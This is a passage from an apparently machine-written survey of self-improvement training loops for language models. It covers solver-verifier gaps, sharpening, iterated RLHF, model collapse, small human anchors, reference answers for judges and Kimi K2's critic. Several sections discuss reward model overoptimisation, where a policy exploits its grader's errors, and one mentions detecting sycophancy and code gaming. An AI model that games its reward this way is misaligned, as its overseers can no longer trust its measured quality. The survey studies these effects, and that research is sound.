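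Song and colleagues observed both effects when they repeated the cycle with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but when the 7-billion-parameter model had many attempts at each problem, it solved a smaller share of the problems at least once. Tan and colleagues later found the same pattern in their arithmetic experiment.

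Song and colleagues then tested the 7-billion-parameter model with other graders. When they graded against known answers, which made f zero, the model no longer lost variety. It still lost variety when Qwen-1.5 72B was the grader. The larger model also accepted some wrong answers, so a stronger grader can raise the ceiling without removing it.

Accuracy gains in the first round can also overstate how much a model's reasoning has improved. Two of the models improved by more than their gap because fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the format the test required.

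Later theory supports the finding that improvement levels off. *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats writing and judging as two abilities and assumes that the difference between them drives progress. Fitting the resulting curves to a training run gives an estimate of where improvement will stop. The paper also finds that a limited amount of outside data has about the same final effect whenever it is added. That may not hold when a policy can exploit its grader, because some early damage is hard to undo, as the experiments on repeated RLHF below show.

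### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, examine how a closed loop can improve a model. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that training a model on its own output can't create information the model lacked. However, a model's usual way of generating text can miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

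Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to two final answers equally often, so each has a probability of 30%. Method B always leads to a third answer, which has a probability of 40%. If the model takes the most likely option at each step, it chooses A and misses its most likely final answer.

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest. Their theory uses the simplest rating, which is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer. A model counts as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives the top-rated answer with high probability. Once that probability exceeds 50%, choosing the most likely word at each step always produces that answer.

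The cost depends on how often the original model already writes its top-rated answer. They summarise this as

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

If the probability is 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to C. A loop that samples eight answers per prompt will rarely produce one with a probability of 0.1%, even if the model would rate it highly. Methods that seek out unusual answers can do better, but the proof of this needs further assumptions.

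In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat writing one answer word by word. Fine-tuning on these picks also improved the models the researchers tried it on. Sharpening can therefore be useful if the model's highest-rated answers tend to be right.

The theory also suggests that repetition adds little. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to p^(1 + 1/λ), where p is its old probability. When λ = 1, this is the squaring rule from *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Three rounds of squaring raise p to the eighth power, as would a single round with λ = 1/7. The order of the answers never changes, so in this idealised case, extra rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

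Real training is more complicated, because what a network learns from one problem affects its answers to others. In the self-rewarded training experiments, for example, the policy's majority votes became more accurate for a while, but the same effect can just as easily spread mistakes.

A limit on information isn't always a limit on skill, as chess programs show, but essays lack the fixed rules that make this possible.

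### Four rounds of RLHF with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well new labels from outside keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes over four rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model provided the labels in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the trained reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

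Each round worked as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trained on these labels, with or without those of earlier rounds.
4. A policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a weak KL penalty.

The researchers varied what each round inherited from earlier ones, and ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

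| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | latest batch only; all batches pooled; a sample from all batches, equal in size to one batch | pooling was best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest batch |
| Reward model | latest only; average score of all so far; lowest score of any so far; one model with averaged weights | little difference among the small models, with larger gains from combining the bigger ones |
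| Policy's starting point | original fine-tuned model; last round's policy; a blend of last round's starting and final weights | the original model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started from the original model kept a positive score even at that distance, whichever data they used. Pooling helped most at distances between 50 and 200.

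Most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 training pairs, while the others had 1,000 each. The 1,000-pair sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch. Requiring the sample to include every instruction exactly once made little difference.

Averaging the scores of several small reward models didn't match pooling. With 160 million parameters per model, using either the average or the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running several reward models during policy training, while pooling takes more compute to train the reward model.

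When each round started from the previous round's policy, fresh labels didn't repair the damage from overoptimisation. The policy overoptimised in the first round and again in the second. Its average gold score then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the gold model was still supplying correct labels. The policy's answers had lost variety, so a better reward model had little to select from. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

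Most methods improved little after the third round. This resembles Gao and colleagues' calculation, in which the benefit of k rounds grows with log k. The logarithm rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. The resemblance is loose because Gao and colleagues divided a fixed distance among the rounds, while Wolf and colleagues' best method returned to the start each round.

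Some overoptimisation remained in every version. The researchers found it by comparing the full distributions of scores from the trained and gold reward models, after putting both on the same scale. The distributions moved closer together early in each round, then apart again as the policy changed further. This was only partly visible in average scores, because two reward models can have the same average and still score the best-rated answers differently, and those answers matter most in policy training.

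Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may not converge. They call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's answers, produces the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in the scores can make a completely different answer the best one.

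These results don't test self-labelling, because the gold model applied the same correct standard to every batch and so added 1,000 new outside labels each round. If the reward model had labelled the pairs itself, pooling would have preserved its earlier mistakes along with its correct judgments. The experiment also used small models and labels without human inconsistency, so the number of useful rounds may differ with larger models or human labels.

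### Replacing old data or adding to it

The advantage of pooling recalls a debate about training language models on text written by other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. Quality fell with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each generation.

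Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw away their old data. In their experiments, models degraded when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data.

Estimating a simple average shows the difference. Suppose the first estimate comes from real measurements and has an error variance of 1. Each later generation draws the same number of artificial measurements around the latest estimate.

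- **Replacing:** each new estimate uses only the newest batch and adds a full unit of error variance. After ten generations, the variance is 10.
- **Accumulating:** the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its random error counts for a tenth, and its variance for a hundredth. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55. It never exceeds 1.64, however many generations follow.

This calculation covers only random error, whereas a consistent grading bias doesn't average out.

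The earlier growth model, with g = 1.3, gives a rough idea of how accumulation affects bias. Suppose one human-labelled batch has no bias, the first grader has a bias of 0.10, and each round adds a batch of the same size labelled by the latest grader. The next grader's bias is 1.3 times the average bias in its training data.

| | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
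| Latest self-labelled batch only | 0.13 | 0.37 | at its maximum |
| All batches pooled, including the human one | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Pooling reduces the bias at first, then lets it grow slowly as the human labels become a smaller share of the total. Over k rounds, the bias grows roughly as k^0.3 instead of exponentially. That would be enough for a developer who plans four rounds, but not for a loop that runs indefinitely, because the bias keeps growing.

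Training loops usually select among a model's outputs, and this changes the theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that retrains on the outputs people pick. If people choose from many candidates according to the Bradley-Terry model, each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. After k rounds the factor is proportional to e^(kr), the same as optimising the reward once with a KL penalty of weight 1/k.

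If two answers start at 50% each and differ in reward by 1, the better one rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Average reward rises and variety falls until only the highest-reward answers remain. Mixing real data into each round keeps the model near the original distribution.

The proof shows that the policy improves by the standard of whoever picks the data. When people pick, that standard comes from outside the loop. If a reward model picks instead, the same calculation shows that the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highest, even where those scores are wrong. Curation by a model therefore doesn't count as outside information, even though it discards most of the data.

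### Small sets of human examples

Developers who can't label data in every round may still be able to stabilize a loop with a fixed set of human examples. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added such a set to R-Zero, in which one model writes questions and another answers them. R-Zero on its own gives neither model any human data. It rewards the solver for matching its own majority answer, and the question writer for questions on which the solver succeeds about half the time.

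The new method, R-Few, draws 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The question writer gets up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
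|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, questions based on documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The first 1% of the human examples produced more than half the improvement over R-Zero for the smaller model and nearly half for the larger one. SPICE, which takes questions and answers from a large collection of documents, did about as well, so existing text can also serve as an anchor without anyone labelling questions.

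The anchor had a clearer effect on the questions. Within 50 training steps, the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 on the paper's scale. The variety later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and long questions contain more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions kept roughly the same length and variety throughout. Both methods produced harder questions over time, though Yu and colleagues attribute much of R-Zero's increase in difficulty to length.

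It is hard to tell how much of the higher score came from the human examples, because R-Few also trains the question writer on the required format before self-play and selects questions by difficulty. On the mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.0 with the full method and 69.1 without selection by difficulty, while R-Zero averaged 67.6. The main comparisons also don't include a model trained only on the 5% sample, which would show how much self-play added to ordinary training on good examples.

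The subject of the anchor matters too. When the researchers drew the human examples from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field, though mathematics examples helped in many fields, and examples from either physics or mathematics helped in the other. A small anchor is thus likely to leave drift unchecked in subjects it doesn't cover.

R-Few trained no separate reward model, and its solver trained for only 100 steps. The results suggest that a few thousand good examples can keep a question writer from drifting for a while, but they don't show that the same number would keep a reward model's preferences from drifting.

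### Reference answers for the judge

A reference answer gives a judge something to compare with, even where no single answer is correct. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, began by testing whether reference answers make judges more accurate. Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets that include human verdicts. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with the human verdicts 72.3% of the time. A better prompt raised agreement to 73.7%, and a reference answer from GPT-4o, with instructions on how to use it, raised it to 79.1%.

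Those instructions were important, since adding the same kind of reference to an older prompt with little guidance gave only 74.0%. Weak judges gained the most from the reference. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% with the better prompt to 69.6% with a reference, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%.

The researchers then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer to each of 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. They first trained a smaller model to imitate these answers. The smaller model then wrote five answers of its own to each instruction and compared every pair of them, using the reference answer as a guide. The answers with the best and worst results became a preference pair for DPO.

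| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, with a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

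Imitation brought the largest improvement in most cases, and judging without references added much of the rest. Showing the judge a reference still helped, and made self-judging about as effective as ArmoRM, the trained reward model in the last row. The smallest gain from references, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is about the size of the margin of error.

Weaker references helped less consistently. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, judging with them beat judging without them by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. It is unclear why the gains differ so much.

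References have an advantage in a loop because they don't change when the policy does. If answers grow longer every round, the judge can still compare them with a fixed reference of reasonable length, and Shi and colleagues also instruct the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference. But once the policy writes better answers than the reference, the judge might reject improvements, much as SPIN treats a model's answer as the rejected one even when it is better than the human answer.

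The experiment ran for a single round, so it didn't test whether references prevent drift. Its training references were also external to the policy, but they came from another model rather than from human judgment, so the judge would pass on that model's preferences.

### Updating a critic on checkable tasks

Developers can also use tasks with known results to keep a grader accurate, then apply that grader to tasks without known results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes this approach in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its K2 model. K2 writes answers and also acts as a critic, comparing them using written rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data from public and internal sources.

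During reinforcement learning, K2 also works on problems whose results a program can check. Moonshot uses these results to keep updating the critic while the policy changes. The company calls the process "closed-loop", although the checks keep adding outside information.

Teaching a critic to recognise correct mathematics or working code is meant to help it judge essays better too. The technical report doesn't measure how much the updates contributed, so K2's overall performance is weak evidence that they helped. The benefit also may not carry over fully. For example, Beigi and colleagues' Auditor transferred poorly from detecting excessive length or sycophancy to detecting code gaming.

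Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. Checkable problems are unlikely to correct this, because they usually have one right answer and reward the model for committing to it. A critic could become better at mathematics and still overrate a medical answer that leaves out real uncertainty.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts labelled proofs before the verifier began labelling them itself. This is more expensive, but it keeps the checks closer to the task because the labels cover the kind of judgment the verifier has to make.

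| Outside information | Comparison | Measured difference | Rounds or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh labels per round (Wolf and colleagues) | fourth round against first | positive instead of negative gold score at large KL distances | four rounds |
| About 11,600 human examples (Yu and colleagues) | R-Few against R-Zero | 2.5 to 3.0 points | 100 solver steps |
| 60,000 reference answers (Shi and colleagues) | judging with references against judging without | 4.9 to 5.6 points on AlpacaEval, 2.3 to 4.9 on Arena-Hard | one round |
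| Results of checkable tasks (*Kimi K2*) | none | none reported | not applicable |

The differences come from different tests, and only Wolf and colleagues measured a reward model's errors from round to round, so we can't use the table to rank the anchors by how well they prevent drift.

### Detecting a bias and correcting it

Finding a bias takes far fewer outside labels than correcting it. Suppose a developer has people compare a random sample of answer pairs to learn whether the grader picks the longer answer 4 percentage points more often than people do. If the grader and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 / √n for n pairs. With about 600 pairs, the standard error is 2 points, small enough to notice a 4-point bias. At Lambert's prices, those labels would cost roughly $600 to $6,000.

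The number of labels needed for correction grows with the training set, but the sample doesn't need to. In the growth model with g = 1.3, outside labels have to make up more than 23% of the total. If each round adds 10,000 self-made labels, it also needs more than 3,000 outside labels. Giving each outside label double weight, as R-Few does with its human examples, would halve that number but double the influence of any mistakes in those labels.

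If the developer already suspects a length bias, choosing pairs that separate accuracy from length can further reduce the number of labels needed. Detecting an unsuspected bias requires the random sample, which is a reason to collect both kinds of labels.
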